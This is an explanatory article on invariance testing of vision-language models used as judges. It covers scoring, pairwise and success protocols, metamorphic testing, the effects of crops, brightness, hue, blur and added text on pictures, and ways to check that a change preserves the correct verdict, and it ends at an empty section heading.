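# Testing vision-language judges with image changes that preserve meaning

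## What is a vision-language judge, and what does an invariance test ask of it?

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images and text as input and produces text. Researchers and companies increasingly use VLMs as judges, instead of paying people, to rate generated pictures, captions or recordings of robots at work. An invariance test checks whether a judge gives the same verdict after the tester changes the image in a way that should make no difference, such as brightening it slightly or trimming a thin strip from one side.

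Testers call the deliberate change a perturbation. A perturbation is semantics-preserving if it doesn't change the correct verdict on the question the judge has to answer. The question matters because slightly brightening a photograph doesn't change how many balloons it shows, but may change whether it is well exposed.

### Three kinds of verdict

In scoring, the judge receives one item and returns a number. Suppose someone types "two hot air balloons on a beach" into an image generator. The judge receives that prompt, the generated picture and an instruction to rate how well they match, and it returns a 6 out of 10. Scales differ between papers. *MLLM-as-a-Judge* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024), an early benchmark for VLM judges, uses a scale from 1 to 5. *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (Huang, Song and Chen, 2026) adds up three ratings of an edited photograph, each from 1 to 10, for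 whether the edit follows the instruction, how good it looks and whether it leaves other details alone.

A vision-language judge may grade an image or a written answer about one. *MM-JudgeBias* (Lee, Park and Im, 2026) treats the judge as a function of a question, an image and a written answer, where the score is for the answer and the image serves as evidence. The distinction matters for testing because brightening a generated image changes what the judge has to grade, whereas brightening a photograph leaves a written answer about it just as good as before, as long as the relevant details stay visible.

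In pairwise comparison, the judge receives two candidates and returns the better one, or a tie if the protocol allows ties. For example, a person might ask two editing programs to remove a parked car from a holiday photograph. The judge receives the original, the request and both results, and returns A, B or tie. Judges seem to do better at this than at scoring. In the 2024 benchmark, scores from GPT-4V, the strongest judge at the time, correlated at only 0.49 with human ratings, while its pairwise choices reached 0.773 on the measure of agreement with people when ties were left out. These are different measures, but Chen and colleagues also concluded that judges did better at pairwise comparison across the models they tried.

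In the third protocol, the judge decides whether an agent completed a task. For example, a user might tell a phone agent, a program that operates a smartphone on the user's behalf, to set an alarm for seven o'clock. The judge receives the instruction and a series of screenshots, and returns "success" or "failure". Judges can also assess robots this way. The robot-video judge in *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) receives a task such as putting a ring on a wooden peg, ten evenly spaced frames from the main camera, and the last frame from any other camera. It returns a probability of success, computed from the relative weight the model gives the words "true" and "false". A threshold of 0.5 converts that probability into a verdict. A dropped object or an unfinished attempt counts as failure.

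### Where the verdicts go

Vision-language judges are used most visibly in benchmarks. For phone agents, a programmer can write code that inspects the device and checks whether, for example, an alarm exists, but every task needs a new check. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) report in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* that benchmark builders increasingly use model judges for this reason. They also warn that a judge that gets 10 to 15% of the recordings wrong can substantially change the ranking of agents on a leaderboard.

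Judges also select outputs. *Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation* (NVIDIA, 2026) describes an image-creation system that generates up to four candidates for a picture by default. A VLM compares them with the user's request and keeps the strongest. This is an example of best-of-N, the general method of generating N images and keeping the one the judge ranks highest. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) uses it with N = 16 and a simple judge, which answers one yes/no question (does this figure show the prompt?) and ranks the images by the probability of "yes".

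Judges have their most far-reaching use in training, where they can supply the reward for reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model receives a numerical reward for each output and shifts towards the kinds of output that scored highly. *EditScore* (2025) reports using one judge for image editing, first to pick the best of several edits from three different editing models, and then as the reward for further training of one of them, OmniGen2. A flaw in a judge does more damage in training than on a leaderboard. If brighter pictures received slightly higher scores for no good reason, training would push a generator to make everything brighter. Huang and colleagues give this kind of amplification as one reason to test judges.

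### Testing without knowing the right answer

The obvious way to test a judge is to compare its verdicts with correct ones, but correct verdicts take a lot of human work to collect. Wang and colleagues recruited nine graduate students to label 931 recordings of phone agents, with two to four people on each recording. Pairs of annotators agreed on whether the agent had succeeded 88.4% of the time, and they had to settle the rest by discussion. Bhatnagar's study generated more than 258,000 images, and three volunteers produced 6,371 labels, roughly one for every forty images. Correct scores are even harder to establish, because two careful people can give the balloon picture a 6 and a 7 and have no obvious way to find out who is right.

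One exception is *Towards Reliable VLM Judges* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tests judges on recordings from a simulated grid world. Unlike photographs and generated pictures, these recordings come from a simulator that has the true outcome of every attempt.

A tester often knows that two inputs should get the same verdict without knowing what that verdict should be. For example, a copy of the balloon picture that is one per cent brighter should presumably get the same verdict as the original. Software engineers have used this kind of knowledge since the 1990s. They call a mechanism that tells whether a program's output is right a test oracle, and for many programs no practical oracle exists. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) proposed a way to test such programs. One of its examples is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. In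 a large network nobody can easily check the answer, but if every link works in both directions, the distance from A to C must equal the distance from C to A. So the tester runs the program again with the ends swapped. If the two distances differ, the program has a fault, even though the tester still does not know the true distance. In the paper's worked case, a faulty program returned a distance of 34, and the reversed query, together with queries for two legs of the route, exposed the error.

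Metamorphic testing is named for the way new test cases evolve out of old ones. The rule that connects the test runs is a metamorphic relation, which *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) defines as a property of a function that involves at least two inputs and their outputs. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, regards reuse as the method's main economic advantage, because a tester can write a relation once and use it in place of labels for any number of automatically generated tests.

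In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) applied the idea to language models with CheckList, a method and software tool that has three types of test. A minimum functionality test is a small set of simple examples with known answers. The other two types are inspired by metamorphic testing and need no labels. An invariance test applies a perturbation that should preserve the label and checks that the prediction stays the same. A directional expectation test applies a perturbation that should move the output in a known direction and checks that it does.

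Their main test bed was software that classifies tweets to airlines as positive, negative or neutral. For an invariance test, they changed place names, such as Cuba to Canada in a tweet about where an airline should fly next. The change does not affect the tweet's sentiment, yet Google's commercial system failed 20.8% of these tests. For a directional test, they added a negative phrase such as "You are lame." and required that the sentiment not become more positive. Google's system failed 34.6% of those, even though they allowed rises of up to 0.1. Neither kind of test required anyone to decide a tweet's correct label.

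An invariance test for a vision-language judge changes a picture's brightness and checks that the verdict stays the same, just as CheckList's invariance test changes the place name in a tweet and checks that the predicted sentiment stays the same.

### The test in symbols

Let x be everything that the judge receives, Q(x) the quality that it has to judge, T a perturbation, and J(x) the judge's verdict. The test then states:

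If Q(T(x)) = Q(x), then J(T(x)) should equal J(x).

Huang and colleagues use this formulation for edited images. For a pairwise judge, they perturb one candidate and require the same preference as before: J(T(x₁), x₂) = J(x₁, x₂). *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which covers text, includes the evaluation criterion in the definition. Whether a change preserves what the judge is meant to measure depends on that criterion. For example, making a sentence more formal preserves it if the judge grades accuracy but not if the judge grades tone.

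The tester does not need to know the value of Q(x), only that it did not change, so the method works without correct answers. This also limits what a result can mean. If the quality is the same and the verdicts differ, at least one verdict is wrong, but the test does not show which. If the verdicts agree, both may be wrong in the same way. Researchers therefore pair invariance tests with sensitivity tests, in which the correct verdict changes and the judge's verdict should change with it, and with equivariance tests, a stricter kind in which the correct answer changes by a known amount.

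A tester can call a changed verdict "bias" only if T really did preserve Q and the difference is larger than the judge's ordinary noise, meaning the variation in its verdicts when nothing relevant has changed. Huang and colleagues check the first condition with automatic validators and human annotators, and the second by running each judge again on unaltered images.

The first premise can fail in more than one way. Ludwick and Hsiao (2026), whose system *SANE* automatically writes tests for text judges, separate three conditions: the planned change must suit the criterion, the test case must carry out that change, and the expected relation must hold for that particular case. With pictures, a reasonable plan might be to brighten the image slightly, since this does not alter the number of balloons. The code might then brighten the image so much that half the sky turns white. Or the code might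 work as intended, but the second balloon in this one picture is pale cream and disappears against pale cloud. Ludwick and Hsiao handle the second premise by allowing a tolerance ε. For an invariance test on scores, the same idea gives |J(T(x)) − J(x)| ≤ ε instead of strict equality.

Research on text models shows why these checks matter. Terragni's group ran about 560,000 metamorphic tests on three language models, using 36 relations, and found an average failure rate of 18%. They then reviewed 937 of the violations by hand and found that only about 62% were real faults. In the others, for example, a paraphrase had changed the meaning, or the two outputs differed but were both acceptable. That percentage is for text and should not be carried over to images, but there are also many ways to mistake a violation for a fault when testing with images.

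### Two balloons, slightly brighter

The prompt for the balloon picture comes from *Fooling the LVLM Judges* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether eight kinds of image manipulation, including increased brightness, could raise a judge's scores. In this example, which uses invented scores, the judge gives the original picture a 6. When the tester brightens the picture slightly and asks again with the same prompt, the judge gives it a 7.

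At least six explanations fit this pair of scores:

- The original might have received a 7 on a second try. Huang and colleagues point out that judges behind a company's interface can return different outputs for identical requests. They saw the need to measure this even though they asked for the least random setting wherever they could choose it.
- The match between picture and prompt may have improved. If the scene was set at dusk and the second balloon was barely distinguishable from the sky, the brighter version shows two balloons where the original seemed to show one. Then the 7 is right, and so perhaps was the 6.
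- The question may cover more than the match. The evaluation prompt in the opening illustration of Hwang and colleagues reads "Score the image generated from the instruction". A judge that gives some credit for a pleasant, clear picture has not obviously misread that.
- Something other than brightness may have changed. Saving the new file can compress the picture again or resize it, and the judge may have responded to that.
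- The judge may sit on the border between two scores. If its internal estimate moved from 6.49 to 6.51, a negligible influence of brightness would show up as a whole point, because the scale has nothing in between.
- The score may depend on brightness as such. Hwang and colleagues suspect that judges can confuse visual clarity with a good match to the prompt. This is the bias that the test is meant to catch, and even if it is present, the two scores do not reveal whether the judge undervalued the darker picture or overvalued the brighter one.

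## Which image changes are used, and what does each do to the picture?

A digital picture is a grid of pixels, and each pixel usually holds three color values between 0 and 255, for red, green and blue. Testers change pictures in four main ways. Geometric perturbations change where things lie in the frame. Photometric perturbations change the color values but leave everything in its place. Degradations, such as blur, remove detail. Additions, such as stickers or writing, put new content into the frame.

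Many tests mix these families. Huang and colleagues, for example, group a black border, a brightness change and a written watermark together as pixel-level cues. This suits their purpose, since all three change the image and not the prompt. But a judge that reacts to a written watermark may not react to a brightness change, so it helps to keep the families separate.

### Changes to where things lie

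A crop keeps only a rectangle of the picture. Its strength is measured by the share of each side that remains. Keeping 90% of each side keeps 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the area, and keeping 80% keeps only 64%. If software then enlarges the 90% crop to the original size, everything in it becomes 11% wider and taller. A centred crop trims all four edges, while a crop that starts in the top left corner trims only the right and bottom edges.

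Padding puts a plain border around the picture, usually to change the framing. A 100-pixel border on every side of a 1,000-pixel square makes it 1,200 pixels wide. When the padded picture is resized back to 1,000 pixels, the content shrinks to 1,000/1,200, or 83%, of its former width. Huang and colleagues get the same shrinkage with a black border equal to 10% of each dimension on every side. Setting the border as a percentage also keeps the picture's proportions. A fixed 100-pixel border would turn a 1,000 by 500 picture into one of 1,200 by 700, and resizing it to the original dimensions would flatten the content.

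Hwang and colleagues try black borders with a thickness from 10 to 50. If those are pixels, a picture 1,000 pixels wide would shrink to between 98% and 91% of its original width after resizing.

A shift, or translation, moves the whole picture sideways or up and down by a set number of pixels. Moving a 1,000-pixel-wide picture 50 pixels to the right pushes 5% of it out of the frame and leaves an empty strip on the left. The tester has to fill that strip, for instance with black, repeated edge pixels or a mirror image of the area next to it. Reflection looks the most natural, but if the picture shows two balloons and one is near the edge, it can add part of a third.

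Scaling multiplies every length by a factor. At 0.8, a balloon 200 pixels wide becomes 160 pixels wide. The term can refer to resizing the content inside a fixed frame or resizing the entire file. Inside a fixed frame, shrinking the content amounts to padding, and enlarging it amounts to cropping. Resizing the entire file keeps the composition but changes the number of pixels, so reducing a picture from 1,000 to 500 pixels on each side removes three quarters of its pixels.

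A small rotation turns the picture around its centre by an angle θ. With x and y measured from the centre, a point moves to

x′ = x cos θ − y sin θ, y′ = x sin θ + y cos θ.

Rotating a 1,000-pixel square image by 10° moves the midpoint of each edge by 87 pixels. It also pushes the corners out of the frame and leaves four empty triangles, which again need filling. The rotated pixels rarely line up with the original grid, so software computes each new pixel from several neighbouring ones. Even a small rotation therefore blurs the picture slightly.

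Half turns, quarter turns and mirroring avoid this problem because every pixel lands exactly on a grid position. In a picture W pixels wide and H pixels high, mirroring moves column x to column W − 1 − x, and a vertical flip moves row y to row H − 1 − y. Doing both gives a half turn. These changes have no strength setting and lose no information, although they move nearly every pixel. A half turn leaves writing upside down, and mirroring reverses it in a way that no rotation can undo.

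All the geometric changes so far apply to the whole frame. *Do Image-Text Metrics Respect Semantic Invariances?* (Agarwal, Patel and colleagues, 2026) also moves a single object within its background. The paper tests five automatic caption scorers, including a judge built on GPT-5, on photographs with one dominant object. A program uses a mask, which marks the object's pixels, to cut the object out and paste it near one of the four corners at its original size. If the object would cross the border or hide something important, the program tries again closer to the centre.

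A pasted object can leave traces, and a judge might react to those instead of the new position. Agarwal and colleagues therefore compute two warning scores for each picture. One measures how much the background has changed outside the object's old and new positions, and the other measures how sharp the edge is around the pasted object.

For object size, they sort photographs into seven groups by how much of the area the object covers, from under 10% to over 90%, rather than enlarging or shrinking the object. This compares different photographs, so it is not an invariance test in the strict sense.

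### Changes to pixel values

Three of the most common photometric changes, brightness, contrast and saturation, can use the same formula. Let I be the old value of a colour channel, I′ the new one, and k the strength:

I′ = r + k(I − r)

At k = 1, nothing changes. A larger k moves values away from the reference r, and a smaller k moves them towards it. The three changes differ only in what r is. Huang and colleagues use PIL, a common Python image library, which works this way. Take an orange patch on one of the balloons, with red, green and blue values of (200, 100, 50).

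For brightness, r is 0 (black), so the formula becomes I′ = kI. At k = 1.2 the patch becomes (240, 120, 60). Multiplication leaves black unchanged, but some programs instead add a constant to every value, which turns black into dark grey.

For contrast, r is the average grey level of the whole picture. If that average is 128, k = 1.1 turns the patch into (207, 97, 42). Because r depends on the picture, the same k makes a tone of 100 darker in a bright beach scene and lighter in a night scene.

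For saturation, r is the pixel's grey value, usually computed as 0.299 × red + 0.587 × green + 0.114 × blue. The patch has a grey value of 124, and k = 1.2 makes it a more vivid (215, 95, 35). At k = 0 the picture turns black and white. A grey pixel stays the same at any setting, so "20% more saturation" can change a picture of balloons a lot but barely change a picture of fog.

Pixel values can't go above 255, so software sets anything higher to 255. At a brightness factor of 1.2, every value from 213 upwards becomes 255, and the detail in those tones is lost. Lowering the brightness afterwards does not bring it back.

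Hwang and colleagues try 16 brightness factors between 0.9 and 2.3 and report the one with the most impact for each combination of judge and type of picture. A factor of 2.3 is more than a slight change, since it turns every value from 111 upwards, over half of the range, into 255. A factor of 0.9 darkens the picture. They report 2.3 for indoor scenes with the judge LLaVA-NEXT-8B, and 0.9 for pictures of people with GPT-4.1-mini. Their "brightness" results therefore combine different changes, some that brighten the picture and some that darken it.

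Gamma correction changes the middle tones most and leaves pure black and pure white alone:

I′ = 255 (I/255)^γ

A γ below 1 brightens the image, and a γ above 1 darkens it. At γ = 0.5, a value of 64 becomes about 128, and the orange patch becomes (226, 160, 113). At γ = 2, 64 drops to 16. Bright values aren't clipped, but dark values can change a lot. At γ = 0.5, even a nearly black value of 1 rises to 16.

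Some programs use 1/γ as the exponent, so a larger setting brightens the picture. Hwang and colleagues use the same 16 factors for gamma as for brightness, but their list of settings does not include the gamma formula. At a setting of 2.3, a pixel value of 64 would become 11 with γ as the exponent and 140 with 1/γ, so repeating a gamma test requires the formula as well as the number.

A hue shift turns every colour by the same angle around the colour wheel, on which red lies at 0°, green at 120° and blue at 240°:

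H′ = (H + δ) mod 360°

The orange patch has a hue of 20°. A shift of δ = 30° moves it to 50° and turns it yellow (200, 175, 50). Grey pixels have no hue, so they don't change. A hue shift alters the colour names a person would use more directly than any other photometric change, so even a moderate shift can affect a judge's output when the prompt is about a red balloon.

Changing the colour temperature makes a picture warmer (redder) or cooler (bluer). The simplest method adds to one channel and subtracts from another. Huang and colleagues add 8 to red and subtract 8 from blue, which turns the patch into (208, 100, 42) and a neutral grey of 128 into (136, 128, 120). They test this shift only as part of an "aesthetic filter" that also raises contrast by a factor of 1.1 and sharpens the picture.

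Histogram equalisation has no strength setting in its basic form. It replaces each value according to its rank among all the pixels:

I′ = 255 × (share of pixels with a value of I or lower)

Histogram equalization spreads a picture's pixel values more evenly across the whole range from dark to light. If half of the pixels in a gloomy picture have values of 40 or lower, 40 becomes about 128. Autocontrast is gentler and stretches the range linearly, so that the darkest value becomes 0 and the brightest 255. In a picture with values from 50 to 200, a value of 100 becomes 85. With both methods, the amount of change depends on the picture. Autocontrast may leave a photograph that already uses the full range unchanged, but it changes a hazy one a great deal.

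### Changes that remove detail

Blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings. In the usual Gaussian version, the weight falls with distance d as exp(−d²/2σ²), and σ, measured in pixels, sets the strength. A pixel two steps away has 14% of the central pixel's weight at σ = 1 and 61% at σ = 2. Agarwal and colleagues use both settings as a control. Blur removes detail but leaves the object in place, which helps them tell whether a score shifted because detail was lost or because the object moved.

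Sharpening exaggerates edges by subtracting a blurred copy from the picture and adding part of the difference back to the original. It doesn't restore lost detail, and strong sharpening produces pale halos around objects. It fits none of the four families well, since it isn't meant to remove detail and adds no new objects.

Noise adds a random number to each pixel value, typically drawn from a bell curve centered on zero. The width of the curve sets the strength of the noise. With a standard deviation of 10, about two thirds of the values change by 10 or less. Film grain is a form of noise that imitates the look of old photographs.

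JPEG compression makes files smaller by dividing the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describing each block as a sum of wave patterns and rounding the amount of each pattern. The rounding affects fine patterns most. A quality setting of up to 100 controls the rounding, and lower settings lose more detail. Lee and colleagues use qualities from 65 to 88 as a perturbation. Huang and colleagues save pictures at quality 95 as a control that should change practically nothing.

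### Changes that add content

Huang and colleagues draw a red box around the edited area of a photograph. Where no mask of that area exists, they find it by comparing the pictures before and after the edit, marking every pixel where a colour channel differs by more than 15 out of 255, and taking the largest connected patch. They also add an inset in a corner that shows the area at twice its size, and paste in an unrelated sticker that covers at most 4% of the frame and does not overlap the edit.

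Hwang and colleagues also add boxes around objects, and one of the authors drew these by hand. Their "beauty filter" uses a program that redraws facial features to fit conventional ideals more closely, so it goes well beyond a photometric filter.

Text is the most common addition. Both groups put the words "Reference Image" on the picture. Hwang and colleagues also add a keyword or the entire prompt in one of five positions, while Lee and colleagues also add a keyword or the question.

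Added text can affect a VLM's judgment because the model can read it. Much like words in the prompt, the text can name an object that the picture fails to show or make a claim about where the picture comes from. It also covers part of the scene, and in a picture that should show two balloons on a beach, a caption that nobody asked for may count as a flaw. Lee and colleagues extend the canvas downwards to make room for the text, which keeps the scene visible, but the model can still read the words.

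### Which tests use which changes

General research on the robustness of VLMs uses many of the same changes. *PARC* (Schmalfuss, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests 22 models on multiple-choice questions about images, with six changes to the wording and five to the pictures. Three of the picture changes should not affect the answer. These are blurring, brightening and rotating by 90°. According to the supplement, each represents a broad class of change (detail, colour and spatial arrangement), and the budget did not allow more because eleven changes plus the original on seven datasets already required 84 evaluations per model.

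The other two picture changes should alter the answer, so they serve as sensitivity tests. Both need questions that compare two pictures, such as which animal has longer fur, the alpaca on the left or the otter on the right. A swap reverses the animals' positions, so the correct answer changes from left to right. An exchange replaces the alpaca with an animal whose fur is shorter than the otter's. To find replacements, Schmalfuss and colleagues took losing pictures from other examples of the same question and marked by hand which would lose to which. Only 5 to 28% of the questions had a suitable replacement, depending on the dataset.

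The table sorts the image changes in six works into the four families. It includes the work by Zhang and colleagues for contrast. Their judges see simulator recordings, so the researchers can vary how they present a recording without processing a finished picture.

| Work | Geometric | Photometric | Degrading or sharpening | Additive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Black border, 10% on each side | Brightness × 1.2; saturation × 1.2; filter with contrast × 1.1, red + 8, blue − 8 | Sharpening within the filter; JPEG quality 95 as a control | Watermark, keyword, caption, box, inset, sticker |
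| Hwang and colleagues | Black border, thickness 10 to 50 | Brightness and gamma, 16 factors each from 0.9 to 2.3 | None | "Reference Image", keyword, full prompt, boxes, beauty filter |
| Lee and colleagues | Half turn, mirror image, flip, rotation up to 7° either way, small shift or shear, white border | Brightness, contrast, colour, gamma, temperature, autocontrast, equalisation | Sharpening, film grain, JPEG quality 65 to 88 | Keyword or question |
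| Agarwal and colleagues | Flips, rotation by 5° and 10° either way, object moved to four corners | None | Blur with σ = 1 and 2 as a control | None |
| Zhang and colleagues | Frames in one composite image or separate; different order of frames | Different rendering style | None | None |
| Schmalfuss and colleagues | Rotation by 90°; swap of two pictures | Brightening | Blur | None, but one picture replaced in the exchange test |

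The shear in the row for Lee and colleagues slants the picture, so that a rectangle becomes a parallelogram. More importantly, Lee and colleagues combine changes, unlike the studies in the other rows. For each picture, their program randomly picks one geometric change and seven to nine others, and applies them in sequence. This makes the test demanding, but if the score moves, nobody can tell which change moved it. The order can matter too. A pixel value of 230 that is brightened by a factor of 1.2 and then darkened by the same factor ends up at about 213, because the first step caps it at 255. In the opposite order, it returns to 230.

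None of the six works uses a hue shift or a plain crop, so their results don't directly show how trimming a thin strip off a picture affects a judge, even though this is one of the simplest changes to make and one of the easiest to overlook.

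## When does an image change leave the correct verdict unchanged?

Whether an image change preserves the correct verdict depends on the picture, the question, the judging criterion and the strength of the change. For example, shifting every hue by 120° turns a red car green, which changes the answer to "Is the car red?" but not the answer to "Is there a car?"

| Change | Correct answer stays the same | Correct answer changes |
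|---|---|---|
| Hue shift by 120° | Is there a car? | Is the car red? |
| Mirror image | Does this landscape include a lake? | What time does the clock show? |
| Crop to 90% of each side | How many balloons are there? (all near the centre) | How many balloons are there? (one at the edge) |
| Brightening by a factor of 1.2 | How many balloons are there? | Is the photograph well exposed? |
| Rotation by 30° | Does the picture show a dog? | Is the horizon level? |

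In the crop row, only the picture changes, not the question. Whether the correct verdict changes also depends on the strength of the crop, since keeping 98% of each side might leave the balloon at the edge in the picture.

### How harmless changes go wrong

Mirroring is easy to misjudge because a mirrored photograph usually looks natural. *Visual Chirality* (Lin, Sun and colleagues, 2020) trained a neural network to tell original photographs from mirrored copies. On Instagram pictures of people, it was right 80% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Writing was the strongest clue, but a network trained and tested on pictures without text still reached 74%. Its clues included watches, which people usually wear on the left wrist, and shirt collars, which tend to button on the same side. On a broader collection that included landscapes, accuracy was only 55 to 59%.

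These figures do not show how often mirroring changes a correct verdict. Mirroring an image of a right-handed guitarist makes the guitarist look left-handed, which matters if the prompt asked for a right-handed one and otherwise probably doesn't. Agarwal and colleagues avoid the problem by using captions such as "There is a [object]", which don't mention left, right, up or down.

Rotations and shifts cause similar trouble when the question is about position. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026), a study of how stable VLMs' answers are, calls such questions a partial exception to its assumption that mild changes are harmless, because a rotation or shift can alter the frame of reference. But answers changed about as often under photometric changes, which can't move anything, so the altered frame of reference can't fully explain the changed answers.

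A program that crops thousands of pictures without checking where the important object is can cut that object out of some of them. For example, cropping a photograph labelled "ox" can leave a good picture of a barn with no ox in it. Image classifiers commonly train on random crops that keep the label of the whole photograph. According to *Re-labeling ImageNet* (2021), about 8% of these crops miss the labelled object entirely. Many of them are far tighter than the crops a tester would choose, so the figure does not estimate the error rate in invariance tests.

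When a judge grades edited photographs, whether extra brightening changes the correct verdict also depends on what the user asked for. If the user asked to make a dim room slightly brighter, brightening the edited photo by another 20% may go further than they wanted.

Huang and colleagues separated out the samples in which their change conflicted with the request in this way. Brightening lowered Gemini 3.5 Flash's total score, the sum of three ratings on a scale from 3 to 30, by an average of 1.65 points in the conflicting samples and 0.16 in the others. GPT-5.5's total fell less in the conflicting samples, by 0.06 points compared with 0.67 in the others. The margins of error for the conflicting samples are wide, but a tester who ignored the conflicts would have mixed two quite different results for each judge.

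### Changing one candidate or both

In pairwise comparison, perturbing one candidate is a different test from perturbing both. Suppose picture A deserves a 7 and picture B a 6, and darkening either one lowers the score it deserves by 2 points. If the tester darkens both, A should still win, by 5 to 4. If the tester darkens only A, B should win by 6 to 5, and a judge that still picks A is wrong.

Perturbing both candidates requires only that the change preserve their order:

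if Q(A) > Q(B), then Q(T(A)) > Q(T(B)).

If only A is changed, its quality must stay the same, Q(T(A)) = Q(A), or change too little to close the gap between the candidates. Closely matched pairs therefore need the most careful checking, because even slight damage to one image can reverse the correct verdict.

Perturbing both candidates is safer than perturbing only one, but it misses more biases. If a judge adds half a point to any brightened picture, both candidates gain the same amount, so the bias appears only when one is brighter than the other. Perturbing both can also change the correct order. Brightening might improve a dark A and wash out a bright B, or a crop might remove the only region where two edits differ, making a tie the correct verdict.

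Judges of edited photographs also see the original. Huang and colleagues alter only the edited image. If a tester brightened both edits in a comparison but left the original alone, the judge could reasonably mark both down for changing something the user wanted to keep. When a question comes with several images, *Same Answer, Different Representations* applies the same change to all of them.

A third option is to show the judge a picture next to an altered copy, in which case the right verdict is a tie. Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Seeing Isn't Believing* with generated pictures that an image model had edited. Most of the edits introduced errors on purpose. Human annotators set aside the edits that deserved no penalty as "score-invariant", for instance because the picture still fitted the prompt.

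With a plain prompt, four judges scored each picture separately and gave both versions the same score in 55 to 68% of these cases. In pairwise comparison, the same judges picked the original 65 to 80% of the time. Khan and colleagues suggest that judges tend to prefer one candidate when they have to compare two, even if both are equally good.

Another possible reading is that the picture fits the prompt as well as before but looks slightly worse after a model has redrawn part of it. An annotator might reasonably decide that the edited version deserves no lower score, while a judge comparing the two versions side by side might reasonably prefer the original. Pairwise tests need the two versions to be equally good, which is a stricter standard than deserving the same score.

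### ColorBench: strong changes and carefully chosen questions

*ColorBench* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of how VLMs handle colour, makes drastic changes to images and uses questions chosen to suit those changes. It takes its pictures from CV-Bench, an existing set of vision questions, and keeps questions whose answers don't depend on colour. Many other testers choose a mild change and assume that it is harmless for all their questions.

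They then shifted the hue by 90°, 180° and 270°, which covers the whole colour wheel. They applied each shift separately to the entire picture, the object in the question, and the largest area unrelated to the question, so each picture had nine recoloured versions. Human experts removed changes that looked unnatural or were barely noticeable, which left 493 original pictures.

A model passes an item only if it answers correctly for the original image and every recoloured version. InternVL2.5-78B did best, passing 86.2% of items. Prompting the models to think step by step raised GPT-4o's pass rate from 46.2% to 69.9% and Gemini 2 Flash's from 70.7% to 73.6%. These models date from early 2025 or before, and they were answering multiple-choice questions rather than acting as judges.

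The pass rate combines accuracy and stability, so it does not measure how often recolouring changed an answer. A model must answer all ten versions of a picture correctly to pass the item, so one that gives the same wrong answer ten times fails. If a model answered each version correctly 95% of the time and its errors were independent, it would pass only 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60% of the items, even if colour had no effect on it. In practice, errors on ten versions of one picture tend to coincide, which would raise that figure. Still, GPT-4o's pass rate of 46.2% does not mean that recolouring changed its answers for the other 53.8% of pictures.

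Liang and colleagues also removed the colour from pictures in the rest of the benchmark, where the questions are about colour. Accuracy fell for most models on most tasks, as it should, but usually rose for optical illusions and camouflaged animals, where colour is misleading. Removing colour is a sensitivity test when the question is about colour, and would be an invariance test for a question such as "How many chairs are there?"

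The design should work well for judges that grade written answers about a picture. If the answer is "four chairs", the tester can turn the chairs purple and the answer will be just as correct. The design is much less suitable for judges that grade generated pictures, because the change itself can be a flaw, as a green sky would be in most pictures of a beach.

Even a counting question may depend somewhat on colour, because people recognise some things partly by their colour. A hue shift of 180° turns lemons blue. The number of lemons stays the same, but a person might no longer be sure that they are lemons. Liang and colleagues had people answer a sample of the colour questions but not the recoloured items, so there is no human pass rate to compare with the 86.2%.

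### Checking that nothing important changed

If a test raises a false alarm, the tester has wrongly assumed that the image change leaves the correct verdict unchanged. The tester has to check the change itself to find such mistakes, because rerunning the test is not a good way to tell false alarms from real faults. In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, 23% of false alarms and 21% of real faults recurred in all ten reruns. There are four common ways to check a change.

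The easiest way to check whether an image change preserves the verdict is to use a similarity measure, which compares the two pictures and returns a number. Many such measures compare the pictures position by position, so they react strongly to small movements. In *An Unsupervised Information-Theoretic Perceptual Quality Metric* (2020), the researchers shifted 64-pixel-wide images by one pixel, which they assumed would not affect human judgments. Two traditional measures then lost almost 12 points on a benchmark of agreement with people. Participants in *Shift-tolerant Perceptual Similarity Metric* (2022) noticed a two-pixel shift only about half the time, even though they knew the pictures might be shifted.

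Similarity measures can also miss a change that matters. If a program erases a small balloon that covers 1% of a picture and leaves the other pixels alone, the similarity will be very high, but the original count will now be wrong by one. The tester needs to know whether the correct answer changed, which similarity doesn't measure. Huang and colleagues therefore report similarity but don't use it to accept or reject pictures.

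Human labels can show whether an image change left the correct verdict unchanged, provided that the tester asks people whether the original label still applies. In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) distinguish this from whether a test image is valid, meaning that a person can confidently give it some label. For example, if a program bends a handwritten 4 until everyone reads it as a 9, the image is valid, but a test that still expects a 4 is wrong.

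The main drawback of human labels is their cost, which invariance tests were supposed to avoid, so testers usually check only a sample. If people find no problems in 30 pictures, the true failure rate could still be almost 10%, at 95% confidence. A sample can support the claim that a change is mostly harmless, but not that the change was harmless in the particular picture where the judge changed its verdict.

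A second model can check every image. Riccio and Tonella studied automated validators that are neural networks trained to reconstruct images from the tested system's training data. A validator rejects a new image if it reconstructs the image badly. This measures how closely the image resembles the training data, but doesn't test whether its label is still correct. The validators accepted 84% of the generated images and agreed with human assessors 78% of the time, but did less well on complex images.

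A VLM can check something more relevant, such as whether the altered picture still follows the instruction. But it may miss the same errors as the judge. If neither model detects that a balloon is missing, the checker approves the damaged picture and the judge passes the test by keeping its old verdict. Huang and colleagues found that one of their checkers, GPT-4o-mini, flagged only 3 of 93 pictures in which they had completely undone the edit. Terragni makes a related point about text. When an automatic score decides whether two outputs match, it becomes part of the test's standard of correctness, so its errors become errors of the test.

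The fourth way is to generate the scene with a program that records the facts about it. Liang and colleagues used code to draw single-colour images for questions about exact colour values, and Zhang and colleagues' grid world supplies the true outcome of each attempt. This works only for facts that the program records, so it can't settle whether a picture is attractive. The record may also not match what is visible in the picture. If one balloon is hidden behind another, the program may record two, but a judge that counts one is correct about what the picture shows.

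### How much change do people tolerate?

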